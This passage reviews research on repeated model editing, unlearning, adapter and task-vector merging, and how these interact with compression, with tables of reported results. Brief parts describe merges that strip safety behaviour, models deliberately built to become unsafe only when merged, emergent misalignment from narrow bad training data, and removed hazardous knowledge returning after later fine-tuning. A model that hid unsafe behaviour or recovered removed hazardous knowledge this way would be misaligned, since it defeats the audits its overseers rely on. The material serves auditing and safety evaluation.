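A correct answer to one question is also weak evidence about the rest of a model's output. Gupta and colleagues edited ZsRE facts as questions and then had the model complete a sentence about the same fact. In about 70% of cases, the completion did not contain the new answer. GPT-2 XL, for example, answered that Martha Neumark was born in 1904, the edited date, but continued "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. They therefore used CounterFact, whose edits are phrased as sentences, in their main experiments. They also point to "ripple effects". For example, if an edit changes who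 is president, the answer to a question about the president's birthplace should also change.

The standard edit scores do not measure abilities unrelated to the edited facts. In the MEMIT runs, GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before the breakdown. The scores also would not reveal a shift in the values a model's answers express.

Results also depend on when each edit is tested. A developer who tests each edit immediately after making it can record 5,000 successes in a row, even if the model has since lost half of those edits.

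### Undoing an edit with another edit

A developer who regrets an edit and has no saved copy of the earlier model may try to edit the old fact back in. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori tested this on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing* (2026). Starting each test with a fresh model, they made a false edit from CounterFact, then used the same method with the two objects swapped. Besides the usual edit scores, they measured perplexity on 1,000 ordinary sentences, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting them.

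Reversing an edit with a second edit nearly always restored the targeted fact. GPT-J again preferred the original object in 99.9% of ROME cases and 99.7% of MEMIT cases. But the second edit moved the rest of the model further from its original state. With ROME on GPT-J, median perplexity was 0.01% above the original after the edit and 0.04% above it after the reversal. With FT-L, which fine-tunes a single layer, it was 2% above after the edit and 8% above after the reversal.

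Scores for neighbouring facts seemed to show the opposite. FT-L left only 10% of them intact after the edit, but 99% were correct after the reversal. A possible explanation is that CounterFact chooses neighbours that share an item's original object, so the neighbours of Danielle Darrieux are other native speakers of French. An edit to "English" that spills over makes these neighbours wrong, and a reverse edit to "French" that spills over just as badly makes them right again. A high score after the reversal therefore does not show that the neighbouring facts have recovered by themselves.

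ROME also caused perplexity to rise sharply in about 4 of 1,000 cases, in the worst case to more than a million times its original value after the reversal. MEMIT had no such cases. The same four items caused these collapses in both models: two about twin cities (Chicago and Moscow) and two about locations (Arthur and Bay). Caddeo and colleagues suggest that geographical facts are tightly connected, so changing one disturbs many others.

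ROME's coding error is another possible cause, if the software used in the experiment still contained it. All four prompts begin with a one-word subject, as in "Chicago is a twin city of", so the key from the bare prompt is computed with no text before the subject. The averaged key is always computed with preceding text, so the two keys may differ a lot. Running the four items through r-ROME would separate these explanations, which the experiment does not do.

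Each reversal in this study immediately followed the edit it was meant to undo. In deployment, a developer may discover a wrong edit only after making hundreds of others, and the study provides no evidence about that case. Restoring a saved copy of the weights is the only sure way to recover the earlier model, though editors that store each edit in a separate module, as GRACE does, can also delete a single edit exactly.

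### Repeated removals from language models

Researchers call a sequence of removals from one model continual unlearning. It can fail in three ways: the model loses general ability, material from earlier removals comes back, or later removals become less and less effective.

Gradient ascent, the simplest removal method, reverses training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. Ordinary training slows down as it approaches a minimum, but gradient ascent has no natural end point. For example, if a single weight θ has the loss ½(θ − 1)² and starts at 1.1, each ascent step with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies its distance from 1 by 1.1. After 50 steps, that distance has grown from 0.1 to about 11.7.

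Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, applied gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B in a sequence of 100 removal requests. A single removal did little harm, but within 25 requests accuracy fell rapidly on both the material to be removed and the material to be kept. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, tested the same method on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They ran sequences of nine or ten removals, each covering 1%, 5% or 10% of the invented authors, and the method collapsed immediately.

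Xu and colleagues propose a procedure called FIT, which does three things with each new request.

FIT first filters out repeated text. Several requests may contain much the same text, and removing it repeatedly suppresses common words that the model needs elsewhere. FIT splits each request into chunks and compares them with earlier requests. It drops a chunk that closely resembles earlier text, unless leaving it out would noticeably change the model's loss on the request. The loss check is needed because sentences such as "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look alike but identify different people.

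FIT then chooses a removal method by scoring how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the request's input representation. The score takes little compute and estimates how much the model relies on that data. Low-scoring requests get an aggressive method, training on random labels. Medium-scoring requests get negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the unwanted text but is less likely to go too far than gradient ascent. For high-scoring requests, FIT adds to NPO a penalty on changes to the model's output for retained data (NPO+KL).

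Finally, to select which layers to update, FIT switches off each one in turn, measures how much the loss on the request changes, and updates only the quarter of the layers with the largest effect.

Nobody outside Meta can retrain Llama-3 without particular documents, so Xu and colleagues built a substitute by generating 600 texts with personal, copyright-style or harmful content and dividing them into a set to forget and a set to keep. They trained one copy of the model on both sets and then applied the removals. They trained a reference copy only on the set to keep. "Forget degree" and "retain utility" measure how closely the first copy matches the reference on each set, with 1 being a perfect match. The score is 0 if the model's result is either twice the reference's or zero, so too little and too much forgetting can get the same score.

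The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after 300 requests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Method | Forget degree | Retain utility | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| NPO+KL for every request | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2% | 53.0% |
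| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |
| FIT without choice of method | 0.14 | 0.07 | 62.4% | 14.1% |

Without the choice of method (last row), the model kept nearly all its general knowledge but lost three quarters of its mathematical ability. An auditor who ran only MMLU would have seen a drop of less than four points and missed the loss in mathematics.

Model size also mattered. On Qwen3-14B, the largest model in the study, gradient ascent still had a forget degree of 0.62 after 60 requests, when it was already at zero on Llama-3-8B. It reached zero on Qwen3-14B by 180 requests. FIT ended at 0.89 on Qwen3-14B, with MMLU less than a point below the reference, but GSM8K fell from 84.8% to 74.3%, so even the best method in the comparison clearly reduced general ability.

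FIT's filter can recognize repetition only if the developer keeps earlier requests, or at least numerical representations of them, after promising to delete the data. The filter also skips parts of some requests as redundant. The record should list those parts, because a person who asked for a text to be removed would want to know which ones were skipped.

The measures in these experiments detect lost ability better than they detect the return of removed material. For example, Zare Zade and colleagues scored forgetting after each step only on the authors removed in that step. If authors from the first step had become recognizable again by the ninth, the score would not have shown it.

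### Repeated removals from image classifiers

The most detailed evidence about removed material returning comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes and are much smaller than language models. Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, trained a network to recognize 100 people from photographs, then removed three people in each of three phases. They compared several removal methods with a network retrained from scratch after each phase. The table gives accuracy on test photographs.

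| Method | People kept: phase 1 → phase 3 | First three people: just after removal | First three people: after the second removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 96.7% → 96.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCRUB | 95.3% → 95.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| SalUn | 94.1% → 92.8% | 0.7% | 37.8% |
| SSD | 85.5% → 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| NegGrad | 88.9% → 90.7% | 36.3% | 92.4% |
| SAFER | 94.9% → 95.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

SalUn passed its test after the first removal, but the second removal brought back more than a third of the recognition that the first had erased, even though nobody showed the network those people again. SSD kept the removed people forgotten only because it destroyed the classifier. SCRUB largely avoided both problems, and SAFER, the method that Park and colleagues propose, avoided them entirely in this experiment. SAFER keeps pictures of the same retained class close together in the network's internal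 representation and trains the network to rank a removed class below at least one retained class.

SAFER did less well in another experiment, where the network classified people by age group rather than by identity and the researchers removed 20 people per phase. A network retrained without those people still puts most of them in the right group, because it has learned from others what each age looks like. The target is therefore the retrained network's accuracy rather than zero. After the third phase, the network treated with SAFER correctly classified 78.7% of the photographs removed earlier, compared with 66.8% for the retrained network, so part of the removed data's influence seems to have returned.

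Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, ran much longer sequences with five methods. When each request covered all pictures of one class, three of the methods removed later classes less completely than earlier ones. The other two, random labelling and SalUn, kept removing new classes fairly well, but the model began to recognize old ones again. With SalUn, this happened to most of the classes removed between about the 35th and 60th requests. A method called MUNBa had both problems.

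They also had the methods remove a random 1% of the training pictures at a time. Accuracy on the last batch was about 33% higher than when the same method made only one removal. This is weaker evidence of failure, for the reason shown by the age experiment. A network retrained without a random handful of cat pictures still recognizes most of them as cats, so this higher accuracy could mean either that removal has failed or that the network has moved closer to what retraining would have produced.

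Shi and colleagues explain these failures by a loss of "plasticity", the capacity to keep changing. In a simplified linear model, they prove that repeated removals can make the weights grow exponentially. The proof assumes that the requests share certain directions in the space of weights, and that the pressure to forget outweighs the pressure to retain in those directions. Each removal then multiplies the weights' component in those directions by at least 1 + ρ, where ρ measures the imbalance. With ρ = 0.05, sixty removals multiply it by almost 19.

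A network remains usable only if this growth is limited. According to Shi and colleagues, training can limit it by making smaller changes in the shared directions, which weakens new removals, or by making changes that oppose earlier ones, which restores material removed earlier. Their measurements fit this account. The weight changes shrank over the sequence, and in the runs where later removals failed, successive changes lay less and less in the main shared direction.

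The theorem proves the growth, but it does not show that these two responses cause the observed failures. One tested method, plain fine-tuning on the retained pictures, has no term that pushes the network to forget, so it cannot meet the theorem's condition, yet its later removals also deteriorated. Something else must contribute to the failures, at least for that method.

### Is collapse inherent?

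Shi and colleagues describe plasticity collapse as inherent in continual unlearning. The results for FIT, SAFER and the normalized editors are evidence against this, since all of them kept working through sequences that made older methods fail.

Sudden collapse looks like a fault of particular methods. A coding error caused it in ROME. Gradient ascent fails because nothing limits how far it goes, and adding a limit helps greatly. In both cases, after researchers changed the method, the same model went through the same number of requests without collapsing.

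There is stronger evidence for gradual loss. It remained in r-ROME after the correction, and MEMOIR's score on reworded facts fell from 0.85 to 0.78 between 7,000 and 15,000 edits. FIT's forget degree on Llama-3-8B fell from 0.90 after 60 requests to 0.73 after 300. On Qwen3-14B, however, the forget degree dipped partway through and then returned to its starting value, so a steady decline is not inevitable either.

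Exact storage has a hard limit, as in the two-number matrix above. In Llama-3-8B, each of the matrices that editing methods usually change can return freely chosen values for at most 14,336 independent keys. UltraEdit and RLEdit can exceed that number because they change several layers and accept approximate values. An approximate value is enough if the model still gets the fact right.

An auditor therefore needs to know how many modifications a given method can make to a given model before the losses matter. A good result after 300 removals is weak evidence about 3,000, or about requests that overlap much more than those in the test. Language models also need far more testing for the return of previously removed material over long sequences, and the classifier results are a good reason to do it.

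A developer can avoid the problem by not changing the weights. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, use a language model to turn each removal request into a short refusal rule in plain English. For each question, the system retrieves the most relevant rules and refuses if one applies. Rules can be added in any order, and deleting a rule undoes that removal. With Qwen3-14B, the system refused at least 94% of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and about 3% of ordinary MMLU questions. As with any filter, however, anyone who obtains the model without the rules also gets the knowledge.

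### The case for batching requests

If each additional step carries a risk, a developer can reduce the number of steps. Pan and Wang consider it impractical to update a model for every request and assume that developers will collect requests and process them in periodic rounds. Three hundred requests in rounds of 25 produce 12 candidates instead of 300, and an auditor can test 12 much more thoroughly. Developers can also find duplicates and contradictions within a batch before changing the model. Batching edits also allows a joint solution like the one that satisfied both requests in the two-edit example.

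Larger batches can make removal less effective. In the TOFU experiments by Zare Zade and colleagues, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data removed information about two authors reasonably well, with a forgetting score of 69 out of 100. The score fell to 4 for ten authors at once and to nearly zero for twenty. Their own method, which scored between 77 and 84 for all three batch sizes, trains the model to imitate a copy of itself whose attention is spread more evenly over the text, which weakens its recall of specific facts. A developer therefore has to test the batch size along with the method. While a correction or removal waits for the next batch, the model also keeps giving the wrong fact or disclosing the private one.

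A developer who has kept the original weights and all the edit requests can avoid applying edits in sequence. At each round, they return to the original model and solve for every edit so far in one batch, leaving out any they have withdrawn. Later edits then cannot degrade earlier ones, and the developer can drop a mistaken edit without applying a reverse edit. This approach is awkward for removals because most removal methods need the forget set, so the developer would have to keep data that people have asked them to delete.

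## Experiments with added task vectors and adapters

Task vectors and adapters also let a developer train each change starting from the original model and then add the changes together, so no training run affects another. The combined changes may still not work as they did separately. In published experiments, some merges lost about 1% of their accuracy and others lost one of the skills entirely.

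### Eight image tasks

In early experiments presented in 2023, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned copies of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, on eight tasks, such as recognizing cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. They merged every subset of the eight task vectors and compared the merged model's accuracy on each task with that of the model fine-tuned for it. Merged pairs kept 98.9% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%.

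Yoshida and colleagues later found that such figures depend heavily on how the separate models were trained. They trained a small version of CLIP separately on each of eight image tasks. In one variation, they trained one of the eight models with ten times the learning rate, which made its task vector several times longer. In another, they trained all eight with label smoothing, which discourages a model from giving any answer a probability near 100%.

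| Separate models | Average accuracy alone | Merged by adding task vectors | Merged with TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.9% | 70.4% | 74.0% |
| One long task vector | 89.3% | 63.6% | 59.1% |
| Low confidence | 89.8% | 51.0% | 54.5% |

The separate models were almost equally accurate in all three cases, so testing them one by one would not have revealed the problem. CLIP scored 47.3% before any fine-tuning, so adding the low-confidence models' vectors kept less than a tenth of the gain from fine-tuning. An auditor therefore needs to know each vector's learning rate and other training settings as well as its accuracy. Yoshida and colleagues repaired the merge that contained one long vector by shortening that vector and briefly training the resulting model to imitate the full-length version. This raised the TIES result from 59.1% to 73.1%.

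### Methods for reducing conflict

TIES, the method in the last column, is designed to stop task vectors from cancelling each other out. It first sets the smallest changes in each vector to zero. For each weight, it then compares the total of the positive changes with the total of the negative ones and averages only the changes on the larger side. If three vectors change a weight by 0.9, −0.3 and −0.2, a plain average is about 0.13, but TIES uses 0.9. This suggests that TIES did so badly with one long vector because a long vector determines which side is larger for most weights.

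Singular-vector methods work on whole matrices. They write each weight change as a sum of rank-one pieces, each a column multiplied by a row and scaled by a number for its strength. TSV-Merge, which Crisostomi presents in his thesis, keeps only the strongest pieces of each task vector (an eighth of them when merging eight tasks). It replaces the columns with the closest set of mutually perpendicular columns, does the same for the rows, and adds up the pieces. Pieces from different tasks then respond to different directions in the layer's input and write to different directions in its output.

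These methods assume that each model has a clearly separate task. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested them on public models whose tasks are less clearly separated. For each of four Llama and Qwen base models, they took 12 fine-tuned versions, merged random subsets and tested the merged models on 16 general benchmarks.

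| Method | Merges of 2 that beat the base model | Merges of 12 that beat the base model | Average change in accuracy, merges of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49% | 100% | +1.0 points |
| TIES | 78% | 75% | +0.1 points |
| TSV-Merge | 22% | 0% | −2.4 points |

Each base model had only one merge of 12, so 100% means four out of four. Hitit and colleagues suggest that task arithmetic did best because it in effect averages the vectors, which keeps the merged model close to its base. TSV-Merge moved the weights much further. The benchmarks measured general ability, not whether the merged models could still do what each version had been fine-tuned to do.

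### Adapters that work alone and fail together

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) did measure the individual skills in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. They drew 25 random groups of eight from 64 public adapters for the language model Mistral-7B and merged each group. In about two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of the score its adapter had reached alone. Only one group kept every task within 10% of that score.

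The losses were very uneven. In one group, averaging the adapters made one task lose 78% of its score, while no other task lost more than 17%. Replacing the adapter for that task reduced the group's worst loss under TIES from 71% to 18% or 19%, depending on the replacement. In another experiment, averaging eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B lowered the score on a film-review task by two points but lowered accuracy on WNLI, a set of two-way questions about pronouns, from 84.5% to 12.7%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the merged model mostly gave the opposite of the right answer. An average over all eight tasks would have shown only a moderate decline.

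The combination of tasks explained the losses far better than the merging method did. Cao and colleagues also merged all 28 pairs of eight Qwen2.5-3B models to look for a predictor of these losses. Four measures of conflict between the weights, including the angle between task vectors and the share of changes with opposite signs, did not correlate significantly with the loss. The distance between the two models' hidden states (their internal activations on the same inputs) correlated significantly with the loss for four of the five merging methods. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) likewise found that angles and distances between task vectors add little to a prediction that already uses the models' gradients.

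Cao and colleagues support the hidden-state measure with a theorem. Its core is that if two models' hidden states for an input are a distance Δ apart, any single state must be at least Δ/2 from one of them, so no merged model can match both. But a merged model only has to match each specialist on that specialist's own task, and if it does, the distance between the specialists on each other's inputs does no harm. The measure also missed some failures. In one group it identified the worst task, but it scored two others that lost at least 30% as easier to merge than one that lost at most about 16%.

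Some failures have a more ordinary cause, which an auditor can find before merging. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checks how much public adapters change the weights and which base model they were trained on. Among candidates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first check found an adapter that barely changed the weights, and the second found one trained on Llama-3 instead of Llama-3.1. In a set of four Mistral adapters, two were trained on the wrong version of the model, although the size of their weight changes looked normal.

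Merging can also work about as well as joint training. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), merged specialists completed as many tasks as a model trained on all the tasks together, but did somewhat worse on a measure that gave credit for partial progress.

### Measuring whether two vectors add up

Task accuracy can show that a merge has failed, but not whether the vectors changed each other's effects. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured this directly. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B on math, code, general instructions and safe responses, and rescaled the resulting task vectors to the same length. For each pair of vectors they built the models

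θ(α, β) = θ0 + ατa + βτb

with α and β running from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. The 49 models form a grid. Along two of its edges only one vector is active, and at the 36 points inside it both are.

For every prompt, the researchers recorded the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next token. If the vectors do not affect each other, the shifts that they cause in the logits should add up:

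ℓ_add = ℓ(α, 0) + ℓ(0, β) − ℓ(0, 0)

Converting these logits to probabilities gives the additive prediction, p_add. The prediction uses the models on the edges of the grid, so nonlinearity in the effect of a single vector does not count as interaction.

Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no", and the base model gives each 50%. Each of two vectors alone raises "yes" to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Adding logits multiplies odds, so the additive prediction is 16 to 1, or 94%. If the merged model gives 90%, the vectors have interacted slightly.

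The interaction ratio compares this discrepancy with the merged model's total movement away from the base model:

R = mean JSD(p(α, β), p_add) / mean JSD(p(α, β), p(0, 0))

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Both means cover all prompts and the 36 inner grid points. In the yes/no example, R for that one point would be about 3%. Zhu and colleagues calculated R from the first token of the response, with three training runs for each adapter and 60 prompts of each kind.

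| Prompts | R, code + math | R, code + safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 2.9% | 3.0% | +0.1 points |
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | +6.0 points |
| General instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | +7.6 points |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | +2.0 points |

The code and safety vectors interacted much more than the code and math vectors on code prompts, but no more on math prompts. Interference between two vectors therefore depends on the prompt, and an auditor who tested this merge only on math would have missed the difference. The difference on code prompts also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models, in Llama-3.1-8B and with full fine-tuning, where it ranged from 4.4 to 9.5 points.

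A high R does not necessarily mean harm. Two adapters trained on the same code data with different random seeds had an R of 9.3% on code prompts, higher than the R between the code and safety adapters. A random vector of the same length had an R of at most 0.5% with the code vectors.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the ratio for new pairs. Before training adapters for summarization and translation, they predicted that each would interact more with the safety and instruction vectors than with the math vector. All eight predictions held when they averaged over six kinds of prompt. The comparisons share adapters, so this is weaker evidence than eight independent successes. A test that shuffled the task labels gave p = 0.083, the lowest value the design allowed. Only four of the eight predictions held on code prompts alone, and three held on math prompts alone.

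### The same prompts in another format

The adapters were trained on examples in the Alpaca template, which is fixed text that introduces an instruction and marks where the response begins. Zhu and colleagues remeasured the difference between code + safety and code + math on 60 public coding prompts. It was 6.9 points without the template and 0.3 points with it. They had predicted that the difference would also fall in Qwen's own chat format, which was not used in the adapters' training, but it was 12.5 points.

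A developer would normally test a merged model in the format used for training, and would get almost no warning from this ratio there. When a user then pastes in plain code, the interaction may affect the response much more.

Pass-or-fail benchmarks are also insensitive to interaction. If a model always writes the likeliest token, an interaction that lowers the right token's probability from 95% to 60% does not change the answer or the score. On a slightly different prompt, the same shift could change the answer. On two benchmarks that execute the model's code, Zhu and colleagues found differences in interaction between the two pairs of +4.1 and −0.1 points, both statistically compatible with zero. Passing such a benchmark therefore does not show that a merge's vectors leave each other's effects unchanged.

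### What the interaction ratio measures

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), a follow-up by the same first author, found that the ratio is low in the training template because its denominator is larger. The adapters have a much stronger effect in the format they were trained on, so the merged model's divergence from the base model rises about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the interaction does not shrink. For example, an interaction of 0.002 is 8% of 0.025 but only 0.6% of 0.32.

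This confirms the earlier study's claim that the template leaves the interference intact, but it changes the interpretation of the fall from 6.9 to 0.3 points, which shows that the adapters' own effects grew and gives little information about the interaction. An auditor who uses R should report its numerator and denominator separately.

Zhu also tested whether the interaction causes merges to fail. For a given prompt, let h_0, h_A, h_B and h_AB be the hidden states of the base model, the two models with one vector each, and the merged model. The part of the merged state that does not add up is

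I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_0

Zhu subtracted the interaction, I, from the hidden states of merged models whose performance had collapsed. This repaired almost none of the collapse, even when Zhu subtracted it at every position in the text. The damage therefore came from the vectors' separate effects, not from the interaction that accompanied it.

A safety vector could make refusals more likely on coding prompts. If it does this to the same extent with and without the code vector, the effects add exactly and R is zero, but the merged model still refuses coding requests. Weight disentanglement, the condition for clean addition, is stricter because it requires the safety vector to have no effect on coding prompts.

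Zhu found that R could not rank merging methods by how well the merged models performed. The distance between the merged model's hidden states and the specialists' ranked them correctly in both a small and a 7-billion-weight model, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' results. R can help an auditor find prompts on which two vectors interact, but the decision to accept a merge has to be based on how well the merged model does each task in every format users will send.

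### Safety behaviour after merging

Merging models can preserve one safety behaviour while destroying another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Google's Gemma-3-1B to grade how harmful a medical request is on a four-level scale, and another to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They merged the two copies using four methods, giving each copy equal weight. One of the methods, DARE-TIES, deletes a random share of the fine-tuning changes before applying TIES.

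| Model | Harm level graded correctly | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged with TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged with DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Someone who tested only refusals would conclude that the merge had preserved safety, even though the model had almost entirely lost its ability to grade harm. The two task vectors interfered despite being nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.011.

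Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the refusal vector being four to five times as long as the grading vector in each layer. They tested this by training the refusal model on far fewer examples, which made large weight changes much rarer. Models merged by averaging or TIES still graded at most 10.5% of requests correctly. The DARE-TIES model reached 20%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. Length therefore seems to explain only part of the result.

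Equal weighting is another possible cause. Averaging two models halves each task vector, and half a grading vector might not be enough to produce grades even without the refusal vector. Testing the base model with half the grading vector alone would settle this, but the study did not do so. It also covers only one small model and one pair of behaviours.

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports on a simpler case, in which five task models based on Llama 2 were merged in pairs. All ten merges still refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, but none combined two different safety behaviours.

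Merging a model with its base model can weaken its safety training, because the base model never had any. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), merging instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with their base models lowered their scores on a test of toxic text to about the base level, but hardly changed their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, since the base model is already public. For a company replacing a deployed model, however, the relevant comparison is with the model being replaced, and the merged model would be worse.

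*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can deliberately build models that pass safety tests separately but become unsafe when merged.

Merging can also understate the effect of training one model on all the data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied models that start giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on bad advice about one. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects in a single training run produced more of this behaviour than adding separately trained weight changes did. A safety result for a merged model therefore does not carry over to a jointly trained one.

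### From pairs to larger merges

Testing task vectors in pairs takes far fewer runs than testing every combination, and it can show which vectors are likely to cause problems. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared models with different kinds of pretraining in 392 pairwise merges, then added all eight task vectors at once. The kinds of model that merged best in pairs also did best with all eight, and the kind that did worst in pairs collapsed.

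Pairs are less reliable for predicting how much a larger merge will lose. In the results of Ilharco and colleagues, a pair lost 1.1% on average. If each of seven partners reduced a task's performance by that much, a merge of eight would keep 92.3%, close to the 91.2% they measured. In Zhu's experiments, R in the training template rose from 0.003 with two vectors to 0.82 with six, far more than the 0.045 predicted by multiplying 0.003 by the 15 pairs that six vectors form. The six vectors also moved the weights further from the base model than two did, so the experiment does not separate the effect of their number from that of the total distance. Hitit and colleagues found that going from two vectors to twelve raised average accuracy by about one point with task arithmetic, which stayed close to the base model, and lowered it by about one point with TSV-Merge, which moved much further away.

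An auditor learns even less from pairwise tests when a developer merges each new model into an earlier merge. If the developer averages A with B, and later averages the result with C, the final model contains a quarter of A's vector, a quarter of B's and half of C's. Averaging all three at once would give each a third. *Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging via Global Singular Subspace Separation* (2026) describes a similar bias towards later tasks in singular-vector methods, which also distort the earlier vectors a little more with every merge. Order matters again here, so the record has to include the order of the merges and the weights used in them, and the developer needs to keep the separate vectors to be able to redo the merge from scratch.

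## Experiments that mix different kinds of modification

When a developer mixes different kinds of modification, a removal can pass its own test and still erase an earlier edit. In the largest experiment on such mixtures, Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied ten methods of editing, removal and compression in 417 combinations, mostly to Llama-3-8B.

They edited facts from ZsRE in batches of 50, using MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning or a LoRA adapter trained on the facts, and averaged the results over ten batches. An edit counted as successful only if the new answer was the model's most likely output, which is stricter than CounterFact's comparison of two objects.

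The removals targeted hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. For compression, the researchers used two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, and two quantization methods, AWQ and GPTQ. They measured how much hazardous knowledge remained with WMDP, a set of 3,260 four-choice questions. The unmodified model answered 58% correctly, and guessing would score about 25%. They also ran MMLU, on which the unmodified model scored 62%.

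### Two measures of composition

Suppose a developer applies modifications A and B. Let s_AB be the model's score on one criterion, from 0 to 1, when A comes first, and s_BA the score when B comes first. For fixed settings, the two measures are

order-free error = 1 − max(s_AB, s_BA)

order sensitivity = |s_AB − s_BA|

The order-free error is the error that remains when the developer applies the modifications in the better order, and order sensitivity is the additional error from applying them in the worse order. If the strength of a modification varies, for example from 2 to 8 bits, Kolbeinsson and colleagues compute both measures over the whole range.

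The formula printed in their paper has a minimum instead of a maximum, but the text describes using the better order, and the tables match the text. For instance, MEMIT edits had a success rate of 70% when pruning with Wanda came after the edits and 95% when it came first. The table gives an order-free error of 0.05, which is 1 − 0.95, whereas the minimum would give 0.30.

### Edits combined with removals

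The clearest example of order sensitivity combines LoRA edits with removal by gradient ascent. On edit success, this pair has an order-free error of 0.00 and an order sensitivity of 1.0, so all the edits succeed in one order and none do in the other. Replacing gradient ascent with RMU brings both measures to 0.00. RMU is a removal method that disturbs the model's internal activations for hazardous inputs and trains it to keep its other activations unchanged.

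The table shows the results for LoRA edits in both orders. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on text the model should retain.

| Removal method | Order | Edit success | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Edit, then remove | 0% | 28% | 29% |
| Gradient ascent | Remove, then edit | 100% | 34% | 36% |
| Gradient difference | Edit, then remove | 44% | 30% | 45% |
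| Gradient difference | Remove, then edit | 100% | 54% | 59% |
| RMU | Edit, then remove | 100% | 30% | 52% |
| RMU | Remove, then edit | 100% | 29% | 56% |

The order-free error can be zero even when the better order produces an unusable model. Gradient ascent alone made the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text infinite, so no edit could have survived it. Training the adapter afterwards restored some ability to write, but perplexity was still 57, compared with 5.5 for the original model, and MMLU accuracy was only 36%.

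The results for gradient difference are more worrying because this method had seemed to work. It reduced the WMDP score to 26%, almost the level of guessing. But after the researchers trained an adapter on 50 unrelated facts, the score rose to 54%, close to the original 58%. An auditor who tested the removal only before that training would have certified a model that then regained nearly all the hazardous knowledge.

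Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that, apart from gradient ascent, editing does not disrupt removal. Their results support this for every remaining pair except this one. The two measures also make this pair look better than it is. Its order-free error on edit success is 0.00, and its WMDP value in the table is 0.30, the lower of the two accuracies. No single order achieves both values, because they come from opposite orders.

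Separate layers do not explain why RMU and MEMIT combined well. RMU originally changed the third layer and MEMIT the fourth to eighth, so the researchers repeated the experiment with overlapping layers. Order sensitivity on edit success was 0.00 with overlap and 0.01 without it. This result agrees with the formula for rank-one edits, in which interference depends on how much the inputs overlap, not on whether the edits share a matrix.

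The study provides little evidence about facts near the edited ones. The unedited model scored only 0.04 out of 1 on the study's measure of unrelated facts, so editing could barely lower the score.

### Edits and removals in compressed models

Compression is the most common final step before deployment. The next table shows edit success with 25% of the weights pruned or with 4-bit quantization. In each cell, the first number is for models edited and then compressed, and the second is for the reverse order.

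| Compression | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 89% | 100% |
| Wanda (pruning) | 96% / 99% | 70% / 95% | 87% / 95% |
| SparseGPT (pruning) | 96% / 99% | 87% / 91% | 86% / 85% |
| AWQ (4 bits) | 95% / 99% | 93% / 92% | 91% / 100% |
| GPTQ (4 bits) | 79% / 44% | 84% / 81% | 58% / 21% |

All 24 compressed models scored between 57% and 60% on MMLU, while their edit success ranged from 21% to 100%. MMLU tests general knowledge, so losing 50 particular facts hardly affects the score.

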